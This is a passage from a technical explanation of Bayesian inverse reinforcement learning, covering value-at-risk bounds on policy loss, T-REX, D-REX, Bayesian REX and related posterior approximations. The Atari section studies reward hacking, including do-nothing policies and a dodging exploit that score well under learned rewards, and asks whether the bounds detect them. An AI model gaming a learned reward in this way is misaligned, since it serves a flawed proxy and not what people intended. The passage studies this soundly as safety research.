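4. For each reward $R_i$ kept from the walk, compute the policy loss $Z_i = V^*_{R_i} - V^{\pi}_{R_i}$.
5. Sort the $N$ losses in ascending order and return the $k$-th.

Step 3 needs only a ratio of posterior probabilities, so nobody has to compute the constant that makes them sum to 1. The index in step 5 is

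$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil,$$

where $z_{1-\delta}$ is a quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.645 for $\delta = 0.05$.

Each independent draw falls below the true value at risk with probability $\alpha$, so the number of draws below it is binomial, with mean $N\alpha$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. The $k$-th smallest loss is below the true value at risk only if at least $k$ draws are, so setting $k$ about 1.645 standard deviations above the mean makes an underestimate unlikely. The argument uses only the ranks of the losses, so it holds for any continuous loss distribution, however skewed.

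For 1,000 samples with $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$,

$$950 + 1.645 \times 6.892 - 0.5 \approx 960.8,$$

and the algorithm returns the 961st loss. A plain estimate of the quantile would be the 950th, and the extra eleven places allow for sampling error. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the normal approximation with an exact binomial count. By that count the 961st value carries about 94% confidence and the 962nd about 95.7%, so a strict user would take the 962nd. At 95% confidence the minimum number of samples, 29 for the 0.9 quantile, rises to 59 for the 0.95 quantile.

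### Why correlated samples weaken the bound

The binomial count assumes independent draws, but each step of the walk starts from the last one. If one reward gives a high loss, its neighbours in the chain probably do too. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) gives the *effective sample size* of $T$ correlated draws as

$$\frac{T}{1 + 2\sum_{\tau=1}^{\infty}\rho(\tau)},$$

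where $\rho(\tau)$ is the correlation between draws $\tau$ steps apart. What matters for a quantile is the correlation in whether a loss falls below it. Suppose this is 0.6 for neighbouring draws, 0.36 for draws two steps apart, and so on. The sum is then 1.5, and 1,000 draws are worth 250 independent ones. The count of low losses now varies twice as much, so the 961st value has a confidence of about 78% instead of 95%, and restoring 95% takes the 973rd. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, 1,000 draws are worth about 53, which is less than the minimum of 59.

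Brown and Niekum ran their chain for 10,000 steps, dropped the first 100 and kept every 20th step after that, which left 495 rewards. Thinning the chain reduces the correlation between draws, but the formula for $k$ assumes there is none. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (2012) derives an interval that allows for correlation, by cutting the chain into blocks and measuring how much the count of low values varies between them. That interval is correct only in the limit of many blocks. So even the sampling part of the guarantee holds for a finite number of samples only if the draws are independent.

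This kind of correction doesn't help if the walk never reaches some region of plausible rewards. Ramachandran and Amir warn that these posteriors typically have several peaks. They focused mostly on the posterior mean because they proved that the optimal policy for the mean reward also has the lowest expected policy loss. Missing a small, unlikely region barely changes the estimated mean, but it can change the estimated 95th percentile of the loss a lot if losses in that region are high.

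Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, under a uniform prior, the chain converges in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of states. The theorem requires every reward to be smaller than a constant divided by the number of states. They say this is not a real restriction, since rescaling all rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but rescaling does change the likelihood. Shrinking the rewards without raising $c$ models a careful demonstrator as nearly random. If $c$ rises to compensate, the bound in their proof grows exponentially with the number of states. The theorem therefore gives little assurance of fast convergence for a precise demonstrator on a large task.

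### Results on the grid worlds

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on the 200 random grid worlds described earlier, using a uniform prior, $c = 100$ and 100-step demonstrations from an optimal policy. The robot again learned its policy with a variant of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The columns for one, five and nine demonstrations show averages over the worlds, and the last column shows how often the bound was at or above the true loss.

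| Bound at 95% confidence | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Held in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 value at risk | 0.9372 | 0.2532 | 0.1328 | 98% |
| 0.99 value at risk | 1.1428 | 0.2937 | 0.1535 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The rows are not quite comparable. Brown and Niekum describe the value-at-risk figures as average bound errors, meaning the bound minus the true loss, whereas Syed and Schapire's row gives the bound itself. The true loss can't be negative, so the average value-at-risk bound from one demonstration is at least 0.9372 and probably somewhat more.

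Syed and Schapire's bound would fall to 0.9372 only with the 23,146 demonstrations mentioned earlier, though the printed formula gives about 11,800. A prior and a model of the demonstrator reduce the number of demonstrations needed on this task by hundreds, even compared with the direct feature-count bound for a finished policy.

The 98% success rate should not surprise anyone, given how the experiment worked. The true weights came from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior. Once the demonstrations are fixed, the true reward is then just one more draw from the posterior, on a par with the $N$ sampled ones. Its loss is equally likely to take any rank among the $N+1$, so it lies at or below the $k$-th smallest sampled loss with probability at least

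$$\frac{k}{N+1}.$$

With 495 samples, the index formula selects the 478th loss, which gives 96.4%. For the 0.99 bound, it selects the 494th, which gives 99.6%. Both percentages are close to what Brown and Niekum observed.

This argument requires that the true reward comes from the prior, the demonstrator follows the model, the samples are independent draws from the posterior, and the robot's policy depends on the true reward only through the demonstrations. The grid worlds came close to meeting all four conditions, but used an optimal demonstrator in place of one with $c = 100$.

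Brown and Niekum also ran an experiment that broke the last condition. They took the optimal policy under the true reward and switched it to a non-optimal action in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration, the bounds failed more often as more cells were changed, except for the very conservative 0.99 bound. The true loss probably tended to rank near the top because the new actions were all wrong under the true reward, while some would have been fine under other rewards that also fitted the demonstration. With nine demonstrations, the bounds held in more than 95% of worlds even with 64 changed cells, probably because the same actions were then wrong under nearly all plausible rewards.

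The bound can also cover starting cells that nobody demonstrated. Each demonstration begins in one of nine cells, but the policy loss averages over all nine. Because the method infers a reward and then evaluates the policy everywhere, it can work from partial recordings or even isolated state-action pairs.

### Ranking three drivers from one demonstration

The driving simulator has a three-lane highway with an off-road strip on each side. The robot's car moves faster than the traffic, so it has to change lanes to avoid hitting other cars. The reward depends on six features, one for each of the three lanes and two off-road strips, and one for collisions. The single demonstration of 100 consecutive steps and the three candidate policies are the same as in the previous section.

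Averaged over 20 repetitions, the 95% confidence bound on the 0.95 value at risk was 0.85 for the safe policy, 1.09 for the one that ignores cars and 2.44 for the one that tries to hit them. These bounds rank the policies correctly, whereas ranking them by the largest feature gap put the safe policy last.

The feature gap penalised the safe policy for preferring the right lane, but a reward that depends only on that lane is very improbable under the posterior. The demonstrator kept moving into the right lane while other lanes were free, which she would not have done if she hated it, and she did not stay there, as she would have if she loved it. Lane weights must therefore be fairly small, so a large gap in lane use changes the expected return only slightly under any likely reward. By contrast, she changed lanes each time a car appeared ahead, and this sequence of actions is improbable unless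 collisions carry a substantial penalty.

Some caution is needed with this ranking, because the experiment had no true reward and Brown and Niekum judged the order by the number of collisions. The bounds of 0.85 and 1.09 are also close together, given that one policy causes no collisions and the other causes an average of 13.65. Both are upper bounds on loss, so the policy with the lower bound can still have the higher loss. Someone choosing among hundreds of policies would also need to recompute the chosen policy's bound on fresh samples, because the lowest of many noisy bounds is likely to be too low.

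### What the confidence level covers

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sampler's random draws, the reported number is at least the $\alpha$-quantile of the policy loss under the posterior. This guarantee is narrower than the phrase "95% confidence bound on policy loss" suggests. With a million independent samples instead of 1,000, the algorithm would return the 950,358th smallest loss, which is practically the quantile itself, and $\delta$ could be tiny, but the robot would be no safer.

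Brown proposes this quantile bound for the original problem of bounding the loss under the true reward. It bounds that loss only to the extent that the posterior can be trusted.

The lifting example shows how much they can differ. With the uniform prior and $c = 100$, the value at risk of the fast lift is 3.8 whenever the nurse demonstrates the slow one. A nurse whose weight on strain is 0.99 loses 3.94 if the robot uses the fast lift, so a bound of 3.8 is too low for her however many times she demonstrates. A nurse with a weight of 0.8 loses 2.8, and for her the bound is always correct. If a thousand hospitals each had a nurse drawn from this prior who prefers the slow lift, about 950 of them would get a correct bound. The other 5% would be the hospitals whose nurses put the most weight on strain, and collecting new demonstrations from those nurses would not correct the bound.

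A frequentist bound, such as one from Hoeffding's inequality, would have to hold with 95% probability for every nurse, including the one with a weight of 0.99, so in this example it would have to be close to 4. This protects people with unusual preferences, which is important for a machine that lifts patients, but it leads to the kind of misranking seen in the driving task. A Bayesian bound describes how probable a large loss is given what this nurse did, which a hospital is more likely to want to know. It is correct if the prior describes nurses well. Frequentist bounds also depend on assumptions, including independent demonstrations, complete features and, for loss relative to the optimum, a demonstrator who acts optimally.

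The choice of prior may keep mattering as data accumulate, unlike in many statistical problems, because many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior if most states have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior if a few goal states have high rewards and the rest low ones. Even an algorithm with no explicit prior can imply one. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's original algorithm, which is of this kind, returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

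A uniform prior is not neutral either, because its effect depends on how the engineer lists the features. If the engineer lists time twice in the hospital robot's features, once from a clock and once from a count of video frames, a uniform prior over the three weights gives time two thirds of the total weight on average, instead of half. The value at risk for the same slow lift, with the same $c = 100$, then falls from 3.8 to 3.11, although the task has not changed. As with the worst-case bounds, a feature that the engineer leaves out has no effect on the bound. The bound also depends on the model of the demonstrator. Brown and Niekum found that their bound often failed on noisy demonstrations when $c$ was too high.

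*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which builds on this bound, argues that there is never one "true" reward, only a set of rewards that motivate a demonstration. If so, a quantile over the set is a natural target in its own right. But computing the quantile still requires defensible probabilities, and a policy that does well at that quantile can still harm a patient by one of the standards in the set.

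Researchers can at least check whether a method computes the posterior accurately. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 random 8 by 8 grids with Gaussian rewards and simulated demonstrators who followed the Boltzmann model exactly. With ValueWalk, a sampler from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the 90% posterior interval for a state's reward contained the true value in 88.8% of states. The share was 90.1% with QVIRL, the paper's own faster approximation, and 52.1% with AVRIL, an earlier fast approximation that keeps only a single estimate of the $Q$ values. A bound based on AVRIL's posterior could therefore be far too low even if the prior and the model of the human were perfect.

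Value at risk depends on the tail of a whole policy's loss, so good intervals for single states don't guarantee a good estimate of it. Bajgar and colleagues also optimised policies for the average return over the worst 10% of posterior rewards. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the optimal policy under the true reward, the policies from ValueWalk's samples scored 62.1 and those from QVIRL scored 49.7. They take this as a sign that QVIRL represents the tail less faithfully than the mean. The simulated demonstrators followed the assumed model, so these figures don't measure how well that model fits people.

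### The cost of planning for every sampled reward

The likelihood contains $Q_R^*$, so evaluating a proposed reward requires finding the optimal behaviour for it. Brown and Niekum's chain takes 10,000 steps and therefore requires solving 10,000 planning problems, each of which is easy on a grid of 81 cells with four actions.

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, saves computation by reusing the previous optimal policy. For a fixed policy, the $Q$ values are a linear function of the rewards, so the sampler can update them with little computation after a small change to the rewards. It then checks whether any action now has a higher value than the one the policy takes. If none does, the old policy is still optimal. Otherwise, the new optimal policy usually differs only slightly, and a few rounds of policy improvement starting from the old one are enough to find it.

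Once the chain has finished, the bound itself costs little. The sampler has already computed $V^*_R$ for each reward, and Brown points out that with a linear reward the robot's policy needs evaluating only once. Its feature counts $\mu(\pi)$ don't depend on the weights, so each loss is

$$Z_i = V^*_{R_i} - w_i^{\top}\mu(\pi).$$

Testing another policy on the same demonstrations takes one more set of feature counts and no further planning.

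All of this still requires a planner in the inner loop. In the driving task there was no explicit model of the traffic, so Brown and Niekum estimated the $Q$ values by reinforcement learning, and any error in those estimates carries through the likelihood into the bound. On a larger task, planning also takes too long. If learning a good policy for one reward took an hour in a simulator, 10,000 proposals in sequence would take 417 days. Bajgar and colleagues write that earlier Bayesian methods generally worked only with finite sets of states and actions, or with continuous spaces of a handful of dimensions. A camera image has thousands of dimensions. ValueWalk and QVIRL avoid the repeated planning by inferring $Q$ values first and deriving the reward from them. Brown instead changed the data, asking people to rank demonstrations so that the likelihood no longer needs an optimal policy.

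## Scaling reward inference to images and large state spaces

When a person picks the better of two recordings, the data include both alternatives, so the algorithm doesn't need a planner to predict how the other one would have turned out. It only has to add up a candidate reward along each recording, which is easy whether the states are grid cells or camera images.

### A likelihood without a planner

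Write $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ when the person prefers recording $\tau_j$ to recording $\tau_i$, and let $R(\tau)$ be the sum of the rewards of the states in $\tau$. The probability of a set of preferences $\mathcal{P}$ is then

$$P(\mathcal{P} \mid R) = \prod_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}.$$

Statisticians call this the *Bradley–Terry model*. It applies the Boltzmann-rational model to a choice between two recordings, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better one.

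Rankings can also carry information that perfect demonstrations lack, because people can compare attempts they would never make themselves. In the hospital example, suppose the nurse has shown that she prefers the slow lift, and she then ranks the fast lift (5 units of strain, 2 of time) above the very slow one (1 of strain, 9 of time). This means $5a + 2b < a + 9b$, so her weight on strain is below 7/11. The largest possible loss from using the fast lift falls from 4 to 1.82.

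Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved that for linear rewards, a complete ranking of policies never leaves a larger volume of possible reward weights than knowing the optimal policy does. They also showed that if each comparison cut the space of weights at random, about seven comparisons would remove 99% of it, though they note that nobody can sample such cuts in practice. Real comparisons also overlap. Twelve ranked recordings give 66 pairs, but if the ranking has no errors, the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 55.

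### Learning a reward that outdoes the demonstrations

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used this likelihood to train a neural network that maps a state to a reward. Their algorithm, T-REX, picks two ranked recordings at random, cuts a short snippet from each and adjusts the network so that the snippet from the better recording gets the higher total reward. Some pairs are mislabelled because a poor run can contain a good stretch, but a dozen recordings yield thousands of training pairs. Reinforcement learning then optimises a policy for the finished reward, which requires only one long training run.

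T-REX was tested on eight Atari video games, with the screen as input and the score hidden. Each game had 12 demonstrations from a partly trained agent, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In Breakout, where the player clears bricks with a bouncing ball, it scored 221.3, while the best demonstration scored 32. The exception was Hero, where T-REX scored zero.

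The method also handles continuous actions, because the likelihood does not depend on actions. In simulation, the two-legged HalfCheetah and one-legged Hopper trained with T-REX travelled further than in the best demonstration, but the four-legged Ant fell short when the demonstrations were better. The reward for these robots also included a standard hand-written penalty on joint effort. On Hopper, performance held up even when around 15% of the pairs were ranked in the wrong order. When paid online workers ranked the Atari recordings, 63% to 88% of their labels agreed with the true scores, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

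A cloned policy is trained only to match its examples, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the examples are nearly optimal. Learning from rankings instead requires a reward that assigns higher values to better runs. If the nurse ranks three clumsy lifts with strains of 9, 7 and 5 from worst to best, a reward that falls with strain fits her ranking, and the best policy under that reward may have a strain of 1.

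A short calculation by Brown and colleagues shows when this works. Suppose the true reward is $R^*(s) = w^{\top}\phi(s) + \epsilon(s)$, where $w^{\top}\phi(s)$ is the learned reward, the absolute weights sum to at most 1 and $\epsilon$ is the error. Splitting the policy loss into these two parts gives

$$V^*_{R^*} - V^{\pi}_{R^*} \le \|\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\pi)\|_\infty + \frac{2\max_s|\epsilon(s)|}{1-\gamma},$$

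where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy under the true reward. If the right-hand side is smaller than the demonstrator's own loss, the robot beats the demonstrator. This is easier when the demonstrator is bad. Checking the condition requires the true reward, so it explains how robots can surpass their teachers without certifying that a particular robot has.

The same paper's algorithm, D-REX, removes the need for a person to do the ranking. It clones the demonstrations, runs the cloned policy with different fractions of its actions replaced by random ones, ranks the runs from most to least noisy, and passes them to T-REX. For each simulated robot, D-REX generated 100 ranked runs from one 1,000-step demonstration. The learned policy scored 2,072 on Hopper against 1,168 for the demonstration, with large variation between runs, and 973 on HalfCheetah against 188. It also beat the best demonstration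 in six of seven Atari games. These figures are the best of three training runs.

D-REX ranks behaviour without any new human judgement by assuming that more noise makes it worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) notes that this assumption may not hold in more complex domains. The rankings can also make a habit look like something the demonstrator values. If the nurse always pauses halfway through a lift, the noisy runs will contain fewer proper pauses, and the algorithm may learn to reward pausing.

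### Bayesian REX, step by step

T-REX and D-REX each return a single reward function, but a value-at-risk bound requires a distribution over reward functions. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which uses the ranking likelihood to sample from a posterior over reward functions.

1. Train an encoder, a neural network that compresses four consecutive frames of the game into 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$.
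2. Freeze the encoder and define the reward as $R(s) = w^{\top}\phi(s)$, where the 64 weights have Euclidean length 1.
3. For each demonstration, add up $\phi(s)$ over all its frames and store the total, $\Phi_\tau$.
4. Run the same kind of random walk as before over $w$ alone, using $w^{\top}\Phi_\tau$ as the return of each demonstration in the likelihood.
5. To evaluate a policy, run it 100 times and average its feature totals to get $\Phi_\pi$. Multiply this by every sampled $w$, sort the resulting returns and report the 5th percentile.

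The encoder learns from five tasks at once: enabling a small network to predict the action between two consecutive encodings, predicting the next encoding from an action, estimating how many steps separate two frames, reconstructing the image, and ranking snippets as in T-REX. An earlier workshop version, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), listed these tasks as alternative ways to train the encoder. The 2020 version combined them because an encoder trained only on a few rankings might lose features that the true reward depends on.

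A count of operations shows why the samples become cheap. Suppose there are 12 demonstrations of 1,000 frames each. If a proposal can change any weight in the network, the algorithm must pass all 12,000 frames through the network again to get the new returns. With the published layer sizes, one pass takes roughly five million multiplications, so each proposal takes about $6 \times 10^{10}$. With a frozen encoder the 12,000 passes happen once, and each proposal afterwards needs only 12 products of 64-number vectors, or 768 multiplications. For $m$ demonstrations of length $T$, $k$ features, $N$ samples and a network costing $C$ operations per frame, the total falls from about $mTNC$ to

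$$mTC + mkN.$$

Drawing 100,000 sample rewards took about five minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor. Drawing one sample with the older method would have taken more than ten hours of reinforcement learning on a powerful graphics processor.

Bayesian REX gives a lower bound on a policy's return instead of bounding its policy loss. Policy loss includes $V^*_R$, the return of the best policy for each sampled reward, and computing that would require the planning that the method avoids. The lower bound is enough to compare two policies, but a hospital can't tell from it how far its robot falls short of the best possible lifting.

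Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with planner-based inference on small grids, where planning is easy. With ten ranked random runs, Bayesian REX reached an average policy loss of 0.019, about the same as the 0.020 that planner-based inference got from ten optimal demonstrations. With only two runs, which give a single comparison, Bayesian REX had a loss of 1.779, against 0.044 for planner-based inference. Where planning is feasible, planner-based inference still uses good demonstrations more efficiently. When both methods had 30 optimal demonstrations and Bayesian REX had to make its own rankings by placing random runs below them, its loss was 0.034, against 0.006 for planner-based inference.

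### Atari scores and bounds

For the Atari experiments, Bayesian REX used the same 12 demonstrations per game as T-REX, again ranked by true score, and drew 200,000 reward samples. Brown and colleagues then trained one policy on the average of these samples and another on the most probable reward.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Bayesian REX, average reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward |
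|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,119 | 961 |

Both policies beat the best demonstration in every game, so restricting the reward to 64 frozen features did little harm to performance overall. The drop from 488 to 135 in Enduro shows that the choice between plausible rewards can greatly affect performance.

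To test the bounds, Brown and colleagues saved a game-playing agent at four stages of training, from A (weakest) to D (strongest), and added a policy that does nothing. In several games, doing nothing keeps the player alive for a very long time, so this policy can score well under a learned reward that adds a little for each step survived, although its true score is zero. Each cell below gives the average return over the sampled rewards, followed by the 5th percentile.

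| Game | Policy A | Policy D | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 17.1 / 7.9 | 57.6 / 31.5 | 102.5 / −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 1.5 / 0.5 | 13.9 / 6.2 | 41.2 / 1.0 |
| Enduro | 324.7 / 48.2 | 526.2 / 192.9 | 245.9 / −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 24.3 / 10.8 | 55.8 / 25.3 | 2,471.6 / 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 45.1 / 20.6 | 150.5 / 63.8 | 18.8 / 3.8 |

The bounds ranked the four ordinary policies correctly, apart from a near tie between the two best in Seaquest. The average put the do-nothing policy last in Enduro and Space Invaders but first in the other three games. The 5th percentile fully corrected this only in Beam Rider. It still ranked the do-nothing policy above policy A in Breakout and far above every other policy in Seaquest.

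Brown later described this work as the first practical approach to automatically detecting "reward hacking", in which a policy exploits flaws in a learned reward. On these figures, it can miss cases. Adding one ranked recording of the do-nothing policy in Seaquest lowered that policy's bound from 842.5 to −578.2, below all the others, but someone had to suspect the exploit before adding the recording.

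Choosing policies by their bounds can also select the worse one. In Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues evaluated the first 2,000 steps of three policies. One trained on the true score earned 2,135 points and had a bound of 19.5, while one trained on the learned reward earned only 649 points but had a bound of 38.1. The second policy's bound was probably higher because optimising one plausible reward also raises the return under similar ones. The third policy, an exploit that dodged back and forth between the enemies' lines of fire, earned 2 points and had a bound of 10.2, so ranking by bound correctly placed it last.

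### What the posterior leaves out

The posterior describes uncertainty about 64 weights but assumes the encoder is exactly right. If a hospital robot's encoder discards the patient's facial expression, all 200,000 sampled rewards give a frightened patient the same value as a calm one in the same position. The spread across samples is then narrow, and the bound looks reassuring despite the missing information.

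When Brown and colleagues trained the encoder without the ranking task but kept the sampling step the same, the resulting policies scored zero in Enduro. In Beam Rider they scored under 200, compared with over 5,000 with the full encoder. In Space Invaders, images reconstructed from the encoding tended to omit the player's ship, although Brown and colleagues think the encoding probably still contains it. They leave detecting when a relevant feature is missing to future work.

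Twelve demonstrations also give little information about 64 weights. The likelihood and the prior depend on $w$ only through its dot products with the 12 stored totals, which span at most 12 dimensions. In the remaining 52 or more dimensions, every direction is exactly as probable as its opposite, however carefully someone ranked the recordings.

This helps explain the pattern in the bounds. A policy that behaves unlike any demonstration can have large feature totals in those undetermined directions, and longer runs make the totals larger. The do-nothing policy in Beam Rider lasted 99,994 steps, compared with about 3,000 for policy D, so small differences between the sampled rewards at each step added up to a very wide spread. The same thing happened to a very good policy in Breakout. It was trained on the most probable reward and scored 401 points over 8,780 steps, yet its 5th percentile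 was −370.2, far below that of doing nothing. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked run of this policy and one of the do-nothing policy, the good policy's bound rose to 289.1. A low bound can therefore mean that the behaviour is bad, or only that it is long and unfamiliar. In Seaquest, nearly all the sampled rewards probably gave survival a positive value, so the unfamiliarity of doing nothing did not lower its bound.

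The percentile itself is less precise than 200,000 samples suggest. In four of the five games the random walk took steps with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight. In a direction that the data leave open, this makes neighbouring samples correlated at about

$$1 - \frac{63 \times 0.005^2}{2} \approx 0.9992.$$

By the effective-sample-size formula from the previous section, the 195,000 steps left after warm-up are then equivalent to only about 77 independent draws for estimating a policy's average return, and fewer if the walk rejects many proposals. Bayesian REX reports the 5th percentile without adjusting for sampling error, whereas Brown and Niekum's earlier method adjusted for it by moving extra places through the sorted samples.

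The method also uses the rankings twice, to help train the encoder and in the likelihood, which probably makes the posterior too confident. The labels in the main experiments were perfect, unlike those from the online workers. Brown and colleagues say their bounds are safe only if the encoder is good, the random walk explores quickly and the preferences are accurate. None of these conditions has a finite-sample guarantee, so the Atari results are evidence that the approach can work, but the reported bounds remain approximate.

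### Other ways to approximate the posterior

Instead of freezing the encoder, one can train several complete networks, called an *ensemble*, and measure how much they disagree. Each network has its own features, so their disagreement can reveal some errors that a last-layer posterior misses. Brown and colleagues tried five T-REX networks on the same policies. The ensemble's 5th-percentile return ranked a policy that does nothing below all four ordinary policies in every game, while Bayesian REX did so in only three. But it also ranked the strongest of the four below the weakest in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest. In Breakout it was far lower for a policy that scored 389 than for one that scored 2, so the ensemble seems to have penalised long runs regardless of quality. Five networks are also very few for estimating a 5th percentile.

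*Dropout*, another approximation that needs little compute, randomly switches off parts of one network and treats the variation in its output as uncertainty. With half of the last layer's weights off at a time, it ranked a policy of doing nothing above all four ordinary policies in three games. Brown and colleagues point out that the spread from dropout doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate, even though uncertainty about the reward should.

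When rankings are not available, a second group of methods can work from ordinary demonstrations. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced AVRIL, the fast approximation that did poorly in the previous section's calibration test. One of its networks outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and another outputs $Q$ values, which give the probabilities of the demonstrator's actions. Training fits both networks at once and penalises them when the reward implied by the $Q$ values is improbable under the first network. Because training needs no inner loop and no interaction with the environment, the method could be used on recorded intensive-care decisions, where experimenting on patients was not an option.

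The link between the two networks is the weak point, because it ties a whole distribution of rewards to a single set of $Q$ values. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call joint training of this kind "theoretically suspect". Bajgar and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the penalty's strength. The posterior reverts to the prior if the penalty is too weak and shrinks almost to a point if it is too strong.

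ValueWalk and QVIRL, which did better in that test, put the uncertainty on the $Q$ values instead and work backwards to the reward:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

Computing rewards from $Q$ values takes only one subtraction per state and action. ValueWalk draws random samples of the $Q$ values, which is accurate but slow. QVIRL trains a network to output the mean, variance and correlations of a normal distribution over these values, and approximates the maximum in the reward formula with another normal distribution. QVIRL can therefore train its image encoder together with the posterior instead of freezing the encoder first.

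Bajgar and colleagues ran QVIRL on two Atari games with 20 expert demonstrations each. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong method that learns only a single estimate. They call QVIRL the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method to train from raw pixels, which is true only if one excludes methods that need rankings, such as Bayesian REX. Bajgar and colleagues could check the posterior's spread against accurate samples only on small grids, and the Atari scores don't show whether QVIRL's uncertainty is right for images. The posterior is also trained only on states in the training data, so they recommend adding recordings from other policies to cover states that experts avoid.

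This second group is also harder to apply to robots, because AVRIL and QVIRL sum or maximise over a finite list of actions, while a robot arm's torques are continuous. The ranking likelihood doesn't require a finite list, but the continuous-control results for T-REX and D-REX are policy scores without bounds, and Bayesian REX's bounds come from games with a small set of joystick moves. As of 2026, Bajgar and colleagues write that the inverse reinforcement learning systems that have reached real-world scale, including those for route planning in Google Maps and driving in heavy traffic, generally learn a single reward with no measure of uncertainty.

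The formulas in Bayesian REX also apply to a robot arm, but evaluating each policy took 100 runs in the Atari tests. That is easy in a simulator. On a ward it would mean 100 lifts, and a nurse who watched them all could score them herself and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the policy's average score, without an encoder, a prior or a model of her preferences.

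## When the model of the human is wrong

The Bayesian bounds described so far assume that people make mistakes according to one formula, the Boltzmann-rational model. In her talk *Optimized Misalignment*, the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan calls this model "completely wrong", though it can be useful. How much harm the error does depends on how people depart from the formula and on whether the robot needs only a good policy or also a correct estimate of its loss.

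### What the Boltzmann-rational model assumes

We write $\beta$ for the rationality parameter, which was $c$ in the likelihood for demonstrations. For two options worth $v_A$ and $v_B$ to the person, that likelihood reduces to $P(A) = 1/(1 + e^{-\beta(v_A - v_B)})$.

In the lifting example, the slow lift is worth 1 more to the nurse than the fast one if her weight on strain is 0.5, and 0.1 more if it is 0.35. The table shows how often she would choose the slow lift.

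| $\beta$ | Slow lift worth 0.1 more | Slow lift worth 1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| 50 | 99.3% | practically always |

Only the product of $\beta$ and the difference matters, so 73.1% appears twice.

The formula assumes that people's mistakes become exponentially rarer as they get more serious. It also assumes that the nurse is equally reliable at the start and end of a shift, that her mistakes are independent of each other, and that she has no systematic bias, such as always underestimating how heavy patients are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that she must also know the exact value of every option, because her error rates depend on those values.

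### Overconfidence from noisy demonstrations

Brown and Niekum tested their value-at-risk bound with a simulated demonstrator who violates the first of these claims. On 200 random grid worlds, the demonstrator took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, so disastrous mistakes were as likely as trivial ones. When $\beta$ was above 1 and at most 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the largest feature gap. When $\beta$ was 50, the bounds often fell below the true loss. Earlier researchers had used $\beta$ values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations.

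Suppose the human takes a random action worth 0.5 less than the best one. Under the model with $\beta = 50$, the odds of such a slip are about 1 in 70 billion. The posterior therefore shifts towards rewards under which the action was almost as good as the best one, and these rewards also make the robot's own mistakes look minor.

The same thing happens in the lifting example. Take a nurse with a weight of 0.5 on strain, who loses 1 whenever the robot uses the fast lift. She chooses the slow lift 85% of the time and the fast one when somebody hurries her. With enough data, the posterior settles on the value difference $\Delta$ for which the model predicts 85%:

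$$\beta\Delta = \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73.$$

The next table gives the resulting estimate of the loss from the fast lift and its 0.95 value at risk. The calculation uses a uniform prior and counts every lift as separate evidence.

| $\beta$ | Estimated loss | Value at risk, 100 lifts | Value at risk, 10,000 lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 0.173 | 0.225 | 0.178 |
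| 50 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.036 |

At $\beta = 50$ the bound is more than 20 times too low after 100 lifts, and another 9,900 lifts push it slightly further from the truth. More data narrows the posterior around whichever reward best reproduces the nurse's behaviour under the assumed formula. If the formula is wrong, this can be the wrong reward, and the narrow posterior makes the robot look more certain. (A $\beta$ of 10 is already too high here but was safe on the grids, probably because one step in a grid matters less than a whole lift.)

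### Estimating the rationality parameter

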